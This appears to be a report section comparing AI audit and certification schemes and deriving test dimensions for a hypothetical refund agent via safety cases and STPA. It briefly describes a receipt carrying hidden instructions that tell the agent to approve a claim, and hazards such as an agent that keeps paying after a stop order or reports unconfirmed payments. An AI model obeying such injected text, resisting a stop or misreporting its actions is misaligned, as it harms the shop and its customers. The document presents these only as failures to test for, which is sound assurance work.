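Other proposals focus on the companies that train the most capable models. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of large frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An audit of these company practices would reveal little about how an agent behaves.

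*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a broader audit, in which auditors would use non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to evaluate both their systems and their practices. Researchers at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, wrote the paper with co-authors. The audit would therefore cover behaviour, but its conclusion would be about a developer.

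This difference matters to the shop because the developer usually supplies only the model. An audit might find that, in the developer's tests, a model rarely tries to leave its authorised scope, which would help the shop choose between models. The shop would still need tests of the agent with the £200 limit and the shop's own payment system.

### Which behaviours each scheme covers

The table compares the schemes on the nine behaviours that a shop would want an attestation of its refund agent to cover. T means someone has to run the system and observe the behaviour. D means the scheme deals with the behaviour only through policies, records or controls, even if an auditor tests those controls. A dash means the scheme does not address the behaviour. The number after each name is the count used by the scheme or its description.

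| Scheme | Correct, consistent work | Authorised scope | Tool use | Manipulation | Data handling | Correction and shutdown | Truthful reporting | Harm to third parties | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 now (5 categories) | D | D | – | – | D | – | – | – | – |
| SOC 2 as proposed (7 AI topics added) | D | D | – | D | D | – | – | – | – |
| NIST framework (7 characteristics) | D | – | – | D | D | D | – | D | – |
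| ISO/IEC 42001 (38 controls) | D | D | – | – | D | D | – | D | – |
| AIUC-1 (6 domains) | T | T | T | T | D | D | – | D | D |
| BSI performance assessment (5 measures) | T | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| BSI risk management assessment (2 frameworks) | D | – | – | D | D | D | – | D | – |
| Agent Reliability Profile, Levels 2 and 3 (6 general measures) | T | T | T | T | T | T | T | D | T |
| Kaufman Rossin's validation of Bretton (5 topics) | T | – | – | – | – | D | – | – | – |
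| OCC framework (16 components) | D | D | – | D | D | D | – | D | D |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 to 15 (7 articles) | T | D | – | T | – | T | – | D | – |

Some of these marks are close calls. AIUC-1 has a D for data handling because its requirements there mostly concern policies and access settings, although hostile prompts may also include attempts to extract data. The Profile excludes data governance but has a T in the same column because testers can check whether an agent discloses a customer's details when that is a prohibited action. Its T for truthful reporting is generous, because testers measure whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy only where they can, and they don't have to compare the agent's account of its actions with an independent record.

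A T also doesn't mean that the test is good or that an independent party ran it. Under the EU Act the provider usually does the testing, and at Level 2 of the Profile the institution tests its own agent. The Profile's row is the fullest in the table, but it describes a working draft that nobody has reported trying. AIUC-1 tests fewer behaviours, but companies have already gone through it.

### The common core and the rare items

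Six behaviours come closest to a common core. All eleven rows cover correct and consistent work. Eight cover data handling, and eight cover correction and shutdown. Authorised scope, manipulation and harm to third parties each appear in seven.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the schemes aren't independent. SOC 2 has two rows, and BSI's risk management assessment borrows NIST's framework. Hsu and colleagues also drew on NIST for their catalogue of controls. Several schemes may cover the same behaviour partly because one influential document included it.

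The core is also much smaller if only tests count. Five schemes test correctness, three test resistance to manipulation, two test whether the agent stays within its scope, and two test whether it accepts correction. No scheme tests for harm to third parties. Eight schemes address data handling, but only the Profile includes tests of it. A shop could reasonably assume from this coverage that somebody had checked whether the agent leaks customers' addresses, when usually the assessor has checked a policy or an access setting instead.

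Only AIUC-1 and the Profile cover tool use. Both were written for agents, whereas a system that only answers questions or calculates a score has no tools to misuse. Those two schemes and the OCC's framework cover behaviour alongside other agents. Mayer Brown explains that the OCC is concerned about "channel risk" from outside companies' agents that deal with a bank through its normal channels.

Only the Profile covers truthful reporting, and only partly. Several schemes require logs, but accurate logs don't make the agent's own account true. NIST's "accountable and transparent" characteristic mainly concerns what people can find out about the system and who answers for it, so it doesn't fill the gap. The gap is serious for the shop because its staff will often learn what the agent did by asking it.

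The columns also omit some of what these schemes and laws cover. BSI measures toxic language, which fits none of the nine behaviours. SOC 2 covers availability, which would matter to a shop whose agent went offline. NIST and Kaufman Rossin cover explainability, and NIST's framework also covers fairness. The EU Act sets requirements for training data, which is not a behaviour but can affect all nine. A scheme with many dashes may therefore be useful for assessing things outside these columns.

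### Why a higher count need not mean wider coverage

The OCC's framework has 16 components and the Profile has only six general measures. Yet the Profile includes tests of eight of the nine behaviours, while the OCC's framework has a D or a dash in every column. Most of its components cover parts of the bank's organisation. Internal audit, reporting, documentation and governance are four separate components, and an examiner could be satisfied on all four without seeing the agent handle a claim.

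Extra items can also fall within a behaviour that a scheme already covers. Four of BSI's five performance measures concern the quality of answers, so they all count towards correct work. The fifth, toxic language, falls outside the table. With the AICPA's seven AI topics, SOC 2 would cover only one more column. Prompt manipulation and data poisoning belong under manipulation, and the rest mostly concern how a company governs its models, monitors them and tells people about them. The topics may be worth having, but a reader who heard that SOC 2 had gained seven of them might expect it to cover much more of what an agent does than it would.

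Two schemes with the same number of items don't necessarily cover the same things, and some counts depend on how items are grouped. NIST lists seven characteristics, but some are pairs, such as "secure and resilient" and "explainable and interpretable". Splitting every pair would give 11 characteristics with the same content. The EU Act also has seven items, but two of them, technical documentation and logs, aren't on NIST's list, and none is fairness or privacy.

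Collecting more certificates has the same weakness. Suppose the refund agent's vendor has a SOC 2 report in all five categories, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with all 38 controls and BSI's certificate for risk management. Together these relate to six of the nine behaviours, and independent assessors have examined the vendor three times. Yet none of the schemes requires anyone to send the agent a £300 claim and check whether it splits the payment in two.

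## How scheme authors choose and justify their dimensions

Whether a scheme includes a test for split refunds depends on how its authors chose its dimensions. Some authors adopt published principles or map their lists onto existing frameworks. Others work from catalogues of threats and incidents, or ask the people who buy and secure AI systems. Insurers could use their records of losses.

Many authors don't explain how they chose their dimensions. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 published classifications of AI risk for *The AI Risk Repository* and found that 25 gave no detailed account of their method. Twenty relied on a narrative review, in which the authors decide what to read, and only seven on a systematic one. A practitioner who doesn't know where a list's authors looked can't easily judge what they missed, though the list may still be good.

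### Adopting published principles

Some scheme authors start from values that governments or international bodies have already endorsed and turn them into a list of qualities. NIST's draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) begins with the OECD's AI principles, the EU's ethics guidelines and a US executive order on federal use of AI. NIST wanted to "encourage consensus regarding terminology related to risk".

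An advantage of consensus is that people in several countries can recognise the resulting list. But people agree more easily on a broad word than on a test. NIST acknowledged that standards of fairness differ between cultures and that ethical values have no objective standard. Principles such as fairness and privacy can also conflict. To find out whether the refund agent rejects more claims from one ethnic group, a tester needs data about ethnicity that many customers would want to keep private.

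Comparing lists of principles can also hide omissions. NIST set its proposed characteristics beside the three policy documents in a table. The table places the EU's "human agency and oversight" next to fairness, accountability and transparency, but none of those three means that a person can stop the system. For an agent that moves money, being stoppable is one of the behaviours a shop would most want someone to test. NIST said it could not claim that its taxonomy was exhaustive.

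### How NIST went from eight characteristics to seven

Changes to NIST's list of characteristics can be traced because its drafts are public. In 2021 NIST sought comment on eight characteristics, which Federal News Network reported. By October it had expanded them to 12, which it kept in the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* in March 2022. The second draft, in August, had seven, which Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on second draft AI Risk Management Framework* lists. The 2023 framework has the same seven with minor wording changes.

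| Request for comments, 2021 (8) | October 2021 and March 2022 (12) | August 2022 and final framework (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy; reliability; robustness | Accuracy; reliability; robustness | Valid and reliable |
| Safety | Safety | Safe |
| Security (resilience) | Security or resilience | Secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy-enhanced |
| Explainability and interpretability | Explainability; interpretability | Explainable and interpretable |
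| Mitigation of harmful bias | Managing bias; fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| – | Accountability; transparency | Accountable and transparent |

NIST went from eight items to seven by merging three technical qualities into one and adding accountability and transparency as a single item (8 − 2 + 1 = 7). It dropped no subject, so the final list covers more subjects than the earlier one.

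The merger loses detail when a report gives one result for each characteristic. In the 2021 paper, accuracy meant that a model had correctly captured a relationship in its data, reliability meant that small changes in the input didn't change the output, and robustness meant that the model worked in settings beyond those it was trained for. The refund agent could decide ordinary claims accurately but fail on reliability by refusing a claim because the customer wrote "money back" instead of "refund". It could also fail on robustness when the shop began to sell furniture. Under the final list, all three results belong to "valid and reliable", so a shop that saw only one result for that characteristic couldn't tell which problem the agent had.

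NIST also abandoned a division into three classes that it had given reasons for. It said that an automated process could in principle measure the first class, technical attributes such as accuracy, without much human input. The second class, socio-technical attributes, included safety, privacy and explainability, which depend on human judgement. The third class was guiding principles such as fairness, which NIST said people can't measure consistently across fields because they depend on context.

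Those classes came close to answering the IAASB's question of whether two practitioners would reach consistent results. In the second draft, the seven characteristics are interrelated and none ranks above another, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). NIST added that addressing them one at a time would not assure trustworthiness, because there are always trade-offs. Those trade-offs are a good reason not to rank the characteristics, but a practitioner using the list must now work out again which ones can be measured.

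NIST explained the second draft only as a whole, saying it reflected workshop discussions and feedback on the first draft. That shows whom NIST listened to, but not why it merged accuracy with robustness or dropped the classes. Still, NIST disclosed more than most authors, because anyone can compare the drafts and see what changed.

### Mapping onto existing frameworks

Some scheme authors gather several published lists, match the items that mean the same thing, remove duplicates and look for gaps. Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, used this method for *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), a set of controls that companies can apply to many laws and risks at once. It draws on the MIT AI Risk Repository, NIST's framework and IBM's AI Risk Atlas, and contains 15 types of risk, about 50 specific scenarios and 42 controls.

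They wanted categories that avoided "both gaps and redundancies in coverage". Comparing the frameworks showed that academic lists covered harms to society well but often left out a company's dependence on outside suppliers, while industry lists had the opposite weakness. A company that adopted only one framework would have missed risks covered by another.

Scheme authors can't find a dimension by mapping existing frameworks if all of those frameworks omit it. For example, if no existing framework mentions split payments, even a careful comparison of three frameworks won't identify them. The sources also overlap, since the MIT AI Risk Repository includes a NIST document. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* also thanks Eisenberg for feedback on the repository.

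The categories are also hard to separate completely. The refund agent's split payment could fall under Credo AI's "AI Agency", "Operational" or "Performance & Robustness". Eisenberg and his co-authors tested their framework by mapping it to Colorado's AI law. This can show that the controls help a company comply with the law, but not that the list of risks is complete or that two people would classify the same failure the same way.

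AIUC-1 also maps its requirements to existing standards, including the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Resilient Cyber, whose writer belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, reports that the mappings cover every requirement. A vendor can use them to reuse evidence it has already collected.

But they don't explain how AIUC chose its domains. The same writer complains that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act never mention agents, and knows of no other compliance framework that explicitly covers unsafe tool calls. If so, AIUC must have found its requirements on tool calls some other way and matched them to older texts afterwards. Such a mapping is evidence that the two lists are compatible, but it isn't a reason for choosing the requirements.

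### Working from threats and incidents

Threat catalogues record what attackers do or could do. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by an American non-profit research organisation, describes methods of attacking AI systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC-1 maps to both. Resilient Cyber describes AIUC-1's security domain as turning attack patterns from ATLAS into testable requirements.

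Working from a catalogue of attacks produces specific tests. An entry on hidden instructions, for example, leads to a trial in which a customer's receipt contains an instruction to the refund agent to approve the claim. But the catalogue is a poor guide to failures that no attacker causes, such as the agent splitting a legitimate £300 refund into two payments of £150.

Records of incidents can include such failures because they start from what went wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two classifications based on incidents. Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and sorted them by the harm, how it happened and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie, at MITRE, studied 135 incidents involving chatbots and linked the risks to possible remedies.

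An incident is stronger evidence that a failure can happen than an imagined threat is. But a count of incidents is a poor measure of how often a failure happens, because somebody has to notice it and report it. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably reach the news, but a shop that loses £100 to a split refund may never find out. Recorded incidents also come from systems already in use, so a list based on them tends to lag behind what new agents can do.

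Someone must also classify the incidents, and a different classification can produce a different set of dimensions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, applies the MIT repository's categories to its records. These classifications were generated automatically, and the database's description of the categories is marked as provisional. Counts of incidents in each category would therefore include the software's mistakes.

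### How the MIT repository arrived at seven domains

*The AI risk repository*, by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere (2026), gives the fullest published account of a selection method. The current version of the repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, divided into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues say that people use the same word for different risks and different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching citizens.

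The team began in April 2024 by searching academic databases for classifications of AI risk. This search, further searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. Software that learns from reviewers' decisions put the most promising ones first, and the team stopped after screening 7,945. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Since then, experts and members of the public have suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

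The researchers copied each risk in its original wording and then used best-fit framework synthesis. They chose an existing classification, tried to sort the risks into it, and changed the categories to include the risks that didn't fit. They repeated this process until all the relevant risks fitted.

Their starting point was a 2022 classification by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas of risk from language models:

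- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- human-computer interaction
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

The AI Risk Repository based its risk domains on the six in "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (Weidinger et al., 2022), because researchers cited that taxonomy often and its categories were among the most comprehensive. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned unsafe or failing AI systems, security weaknesses, and competition between developers or failures of governance. The repository added a seventh domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". It also replaced information hazards with "privacy and security" and made competition and governance subdomains of socioeconomic and environmental harm.

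They also built a second classification, by cause, which records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after release. They needed two classifications because some source documents described how, when or why risks arise without going into specific harms, while others listed hazards and harms without exploring their causes. A broad category from the first group, such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", doesn't correspond to a narrow one such as "noisy training data".

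The method has a clear rule for adding a category, which most schemes lack. If enough risks don't fit any existing category, the list has to change. The results still depend on the framework the method starts from, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that an existing framework influences how risks are seen. If they had started with a classification of robots, physical injury might have become its own domain.

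Other limits of the repository matter more for an attestation. One person classified each risk, with discussion where needed, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. A split refund could count as "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" or as "lack of capability or robustness", depending on why the reader thinks it happened. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is. In the earlier version, exposure to toxic content made up 8% of the listed risks and multi-agent risks 3%. These figures reflect how often authors listed each kind of risk, so they don't justify testing the refund agent's language more thoroughly than its dealings with other agents.

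The average document covered eight of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of documents covered multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks pay more attention to such risks. A scheme author can best use the repository by going through all 24 subdomains and giving a reason for each one the scheme leaves out.

They also suggest that auditors structure their work around the seven domains. The domains are a reasonable summary of what people have written about AI in general, but they are poorly suited to the shop's much narrower decision about whether to install the refund agent. The agent's wrong decisions, breaches of its limits and trouble with other agents would mostly fall into the seventh domain, while socioeconomic and environmental harm would have six subdomains with little bearing on that decision.

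### Asking buyers and security officers

An author can also ask the people who will rely on the conclusion what would change their decisions. This is the most direct way to meet the IAASB's test of relevance. The author then groups the concerns these people raise into dimensions.

Resilient Cyber says that a consortium including Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle, Databricks and HubSpot developed AIUC-1. It values their involvement because they are "actively deploying agents at enterprise scale". It also quotes Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's chief information security officer, as saying that "we need a SOC 2 for AI agents". These are reasons to want a standard for agents, but Resilient Cyber doesn't explain why the standard should have six domains, or why it should have these six.

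People can only ask about failures they can imagine. A shop's manager would probably ask whether the agent can spend more than £200, but might not think to ask whether it can do so in two payments. Security officers are likely to think first of attacks and leaks because preventing them is their job. Some members of the consortium, such as Salesforce, also sell agents, so they have an interest in which tests a certificate requires. Their engineers may know more than any buyer about how agents fail, which is a good reason to consult them, but not to let them decide alone.

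A public consultation reaches more people, although they may mostly refine the list they are given. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, asked for comments on its practices for the responsible adoption of AI, including whether it had missed any risks. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* found no missing top-level category, but asked for better measures of the risks already listed, such as the largest payment an agent can make and how quickly it can make several.

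Authors can also consult people after drafting a set of dimensions. Kim and colleagues derived five requirements for an assurance process, such as giving clear instructions, from the shortcomings of existing tools. They then tried their process on two systems and interviewed six experts, who gave early evidence that it was sound and usable. The trials mattered because an expert may approve a requirement on paper that proves unworkable on a real system. But all six experts were practitioners in assurance, auditing or governance, so the interviews couldn't establish whether the people affected by a system would have asked for something else.

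### Using insurance losses

Insurers have records of what failures cost, at least for the customers they cover. A scheme author could group past claims by cause, total the cost of each group, and give each of the most expensive causes its own dimension. The result would reflect real consequences better than a count of mentions in academic papers.

AIUC is well placed to choose its domains from insurance claims because it insures the agents it certifies. Neither Resilient Cyber nor *What to Make of AIUC-1* reports that AIUC did so. The company was new when it launched the standard in 2025, so it can't have had a long history of claims to work from.

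A short claims history is a serious weakness because it can miss rare failures, which may be the most expensive. Suppose each insured refund agent independently has a 2% chance per year of a major customer data leak. An insurer that covers ten agents has an 82% chance of seeing no such leak in a year (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and one that covers 100 agents still has about a 13% chance. An author who relied on that year's claims could leave out privacy but keep a dimension for small overpayments.

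Insurers also don't normally pay for near misses, such as excessive refunds that the payment software blocks, so their claims records leave these out. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that financial institutions classify near misses along with incidents, and record each failure's source, type and consequences, how long it took to detect, and which control prevented or limited the loss. These records would be a much better basis for choosing dimensions than payouts alone.

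### The conflict of interest at AIUC

AIUC wrote AIUC-1, tests agents against it, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser considers these incentives the most consequential question about the standard. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser adds that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business and may be tempted to promise an easy audit.

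The conflict of interest could affect the choice of dimensions as well as the test results. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to leave out a dimension that most vendors would fail. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it. That payment model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

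According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would bear the losses on agents it certified. A credit rating agency, by contrast, doesn't have to repay investors when a bond it rated highly fails. If AIUC insured the refund agent against overpayments, it would lose money by certifying an agent that split refunds, so it would have a good reason to test for split refunds.

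The argument is weaker for people outside the insurance contract. Liability insurance can cover them, but usually only if they have a valid claim against the insured company. Suppose a failure causes total harm H, a share q of it leads to successful claims, and the policy covers a share c of those claims. The insurer then bears

q·c·H

For a shop that can check its own accounts, q may be close to 1. But if the agent wrongly accepts claims that parcels never arrived, and 1,000 delivery drivers each lose £50 in pay, the harm is £50,000. If only 20 drivers discover the cause and recover their money, q is 0.02. The insurer then pays at most £1,000, so it has a financial reason to prevent only that much of the harm.

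The share falls further if the policy excludes such claims, if AIUC passes part of the risk to other insurers, or if the vendor buys the certificate without the insurance. An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by raising the premium, which would protect AIUC's finances without warning anyone who relied on the certificate.

However, self-interest probably doesn't explain all of AIUC-1's requirements. According to Resilient Cyber, its society domain requires vendors to prevent misuse of their agents for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The victims would mostly be outsiders, and the damage could far exceed what any insurance policy covers. But Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains. The evidence behind the certificate may therefore be weakest where AIUC has least to lose from a failure.

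AIUC is independent of the vendors because it doesn't build their agents. Kim and colleagues use outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest in the same way. But being independent of vendors doesn't make AIUC independent of its own criteria. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that people who aren't involved in developing or operating an AI system challenge the test plan and the thresholds. An outside body could do the same for AIUC-1's domains. The AICPA might do this through the joint certification, if its work includes reviewing the criteria.

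Zeltser points out that AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own authority, and neither his account nor Resilient Cyber's describes how AIUC chose the domains. For now, a practitioner would therefore be unwise to apply the IAASB's presumption that criteria are suitable if a recognised expert body developed them openly. The practitioner can still use AIUC-1 after checking it against the five tests of suitability. NIST developed its characteristics openly, but they are too general to test without further work.

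### Questions to ask about a published set

**What evidence would add a dimension?** A good answer describes a finding that would lead the authors to add one, such as a serious failure that none of the existing requirements would have caught. A reader can apply the split refund example to any scheme by asking which dimension covers it and which test would detect it. If the authors can name a dimension but no test, the scheme needs a new requirement rather than a new dimension. If they can name neither, the reader should ask how many such failures, or how large a loss, would persuade them to change the list. If they say their dimensions already cover everything, the dimensions may be too broad for any finding to count against them.

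Scheme authors seem to find it harder to remove a dimension than to add one, since a shorter list can look less thorough. A dimension is hard to justify if no result on it would change a reader's decision, or if competent testers can't agree on how to measure it. In the second case, it may be better to try improving the tests before removing the dimension, particularly if the behaviour could cause serious harm. A dimension's absence from most other lists isn't a good reason to remove it. The welfare of AI systems appears in only 3% of the documents in the MIT repository, but Slattery and colleagues argue that it deserves attention until people can confidently rule out that advanced systems are sentient. Scheme authors should also say whether they have ever removed or merged dimensions, and what readers lost as a result.

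**Who was consulted, and what did they change?** Published comments and successive drafts are better evidence than a list of well-known companies, because a company may be listed without having commented on the dimensions. It also matters who was not consulted. For the refund agent, the authors should have heard from employees who take over difficult claims, customers whose claims it refuses and drivers whom it might wrongly blame. None of them would buy the certificate, so an author who consults only buyers and vendors is unlikely to hear from them.

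## Deriving the dimensions from hazards with a safety case

Safety engineers start from the particular system. They ask which losses the people it affects would find unacceptable, and which states of the system could lead to those losses. The answers determine what someone has to show before the system goes into use, and therefore which dimensions an attestation would need. Authors who start instead from published principles, catalogues of threats or buyers' worries can easily overlook people the system might harm, such as a driver whom the refund agent wrongly blames.

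### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes its parts. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, and evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument connects the two in steps, each using narrower claims to support a broader one, up to a top claim about the whole system.

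For the refund agent, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for the shop described in its scope statement. One of the narrower claims would concern the refund limit, and the vendor might support it like this:

- **Claim:** No customer receives more than £200 on one order unless an employee has approved it.
- **Argument:** Every refund goes through the payment software, which rejects any unapproved refund above £200.
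- **Evidence:** A review of the code, and a test in which the software rejected 1,000 such refunds.

The evidence is good, but the split refunds show that the claim doesn't follow from it. The argument also needs the premise that the agent makes only one payment on each order. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to have no gaps of this kind. Any remaining doubt has to appear in the case, with reasons for thinking the risk is negligible.

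Bloomfield and Rushby also explain why test results need a supporting argument. If all an engineer knows about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about even. If the engineer was already 95% confident that the system had no faults, the same test would make another 10n hours without failure likely. That prior confidence comes from understanding how the system works internally, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

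They therefore prefer to surround a model with simple, conventional software that blocks harmful actions. For the refund agent, this software could add up all the payments on an order before allowing another. The claim about the limit would then depend on a small amount of ordinary code rather than on the model's behaviour.

### How STPA finds unsafe actions

A safety case organises claims, but engineers need hazard analysis to find out which claims to make. One of the most influential methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Many older methods trace accidents to chains of component failures. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, because an accident can also happen when every component works as designed but nothing enforces a necessary limit. The split refund is a small example of such an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby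 call these "system failures" and include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the banking collapse of 2008 among them.

John Thomas sets out four steps in the *STPA Handbook*:

1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
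4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

A controller can act unsafely by not taking an action when it is needed, taking it when it is harmful, taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. In Thomas's example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, the controller might fail to brake during landing, brake during a normal take-off, brake too late after touchdown, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed enough. Stopping too soon or continuing too long is possible only for actions that have a duration.

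### Working through the refund agent

Thomas recommends asking everyone with a stake in the system what they value and defining a loss for each thing they name. For the refund agent, the shop could lose money, a customer could lose money or privacy, and an outsider such as a delivery driver could lose pay.

The handbook defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Thomas advises analysts to list no more than about seven to ten hazards and to leave causes out of them, since naming one cause this early makes others easier to overlook. For example, "The agent misreads a receipt" is a cause, so it doesn't belong in the table.

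| Hazard | State of the system | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Excess payment | Payments on an order exceed what the shop owes, or exceed £200 without an employee's approval | The shop's money |
| Unpaid claim | A valid claim is still unpaid after the date the shop promised | A customer's money |
| Exposed data | Someone can see personal data without being entitled to | A customer's privacy |
| False account | The shop's records or messages give a wrong account of an order | The shop's or a customer's money, or a driver's pay |

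Two payments of £150 cost the shop nothing extra if it owes the customer £300. The state still counts as a hazard because, in the worst case, the claim is false and an employee would have refused it.

The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. For example, payments on an order must not exceed £200 in total without approval. The handbook also recommends constraints for what should happen if a hazard occurs anyway, such as requiring the shop to notice an excess payment and try to recover the money. Someone listing only the agent's good behaviours could easily forget this requirement.

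In the control structure, employees approve large refunds and can stop the agent, the agent orders payments and sends messages, and the payment software moves the money. Information also has to travel back. The agent needs an up-to-date record of earlier refunds on an order to keep that order's total within the limit. If the record updates only once a night, the practitioner has found a fault before running any trials.

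The analyst then checks each of the agent's actions for the ways it could be unsafe.

| Action | Not taken when needed | Taken when harmful | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | A valid £50 claim gets no payment | The agent pays £150 on an order that has already had £150 without approval | The agent pays again before learning whether the first payment went through | Not applicable |
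| Pass a claim to an employee | The agent settles a £300 claim itself | The agent passes on so many simple claims that employees can't keep up | The agent pays part of a claim and then passes it on | Not applicable |
| Report an outcome | A customer never learns that a payment failed | A reply contains another customer's address, or a record blames a driver for a parcel that arrived | The agent reports a payment before the payment service confirms it | Not applicable |
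| Work through the queue | Claims wait unread all weekend | The agent uses order records that the shop knows are wrong | The agent starts before the latest payment records arrive | The agent keeps paying after an employee orders a stop, or stops halfway through a claim |

Every entry needs a context, because a £150 payment is usually harmless. The analyst would do the same for the employees' actions. An employee who can't see that the agent has already paid £150 of a £300 claim might approve the full amount, and the customer would receive £450.

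Thomas tells analysts to keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not be good enough. The split refund therefore stays in the analysis even if an analyst believes the payment software already enforces the limit.

In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. The agent might split a refund because its instructions don't say whether the limit applies to a payment or an order, because the earlier payment is missing from its records, because the customer asked for two payments, or because a receipt contained hidden text telling it to. Each cause suggests a different trial and repair. The analyst also considers safe actions that fail, such as a correct handoff that the queue software loses.

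Grouping the unsafe actions gives seven behaviours that need evidence:

| Behaviour | Hazard it prevents | A trial that could reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the total paid on an order within its authority | Excess payment | A customer asks for £300 in two parts |
| Learning the result of one payment before sending another | Excess payment | The payment service responds slowly |
| Paying valid claims on time | Unpaid claim | A customer gives the right details in an unusual form |
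| Passing on the right claims before paying any part of them | Excess payment, unpaid claim | Large claims arrive among many small ones |
| Stopping when told, with no claim left half settled | Excess payment, unpaid claim | An employee orders a stop just after a payment |
| Reporting and recording only what it has confirmed | False account | A payment fails after the agent sends it |
| Disclosing data only to people entitled to it | Exposed data | Two customers have the same name |

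### Comparing the derived set with AIUC-1

AIUC-1's six domains could cover most of these behaviours, but they wouldn't lead a tester to ask whether the agent pays part of a claim before passing it on. That question comes from the order of events in this particular shop. A tester could also easily miss the driver's pay, because it appears in neither the shop's accounts nor the vendor's.

The derived set also has omissions. It has no separate dimension for security. Manipulation appears only as a possible cause of an excess payment or a leak, so a security officer would have to check all seven results to judge how well the agent resists it. The set also doesn't cover whether the vendor trains models on customers' messages, because the control structure left the vendor out. AIUC-1 covers this in requirement A001.

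An overall result could also hide unfair treatment. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims overall, but 10% of those from the tenth of customers who write in imperfect English. The result for "paying valid claims" would show only the 2%, and nobody would see the difference without comparing the groups. AIUC-1's society domain gives a tester a reason to compare them.

### Safety cases for vehicles and other physical systems

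UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. The third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). The manufacturer writes a safety case, which must address topics the standard prescribes (UL, *Intent and key principles*).

Each clause contains a requirement and a list of "prompt elements", which may be mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended (Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*). A manufacturer may leave out topics that don't apply to its vehicle and can expand the case to cover its own concerns (*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*). The scope of the third edition, on the website of the American standards institute ANSI, describes the requirements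 as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so design teams are supposed to add relevant items of their own.

UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a way to find hazards. The 2020 edition required a hazard log but accepted any reasonable method of making the list, according to ANSI's description. A manufacturer could use STPA or something much less thorough, so catching an incomplete list depends largely on the assessor. Mobility Engineering quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, as saying that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it. He thinks the standard is valuable because it makes a company put together a structured argument for its top-level claim.

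The University of York publishes AMLAS, which is guidance for machine-learned components such as the object detector in a self-driving car, and SACE, which is guidance for whole autonomous systems. People have also applied AMLAS in healthcare and aerospace. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) describes autonomous systems as able to take decisions without direct human control, often in complex and changing surroundings. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) issued version 1.1 in July.

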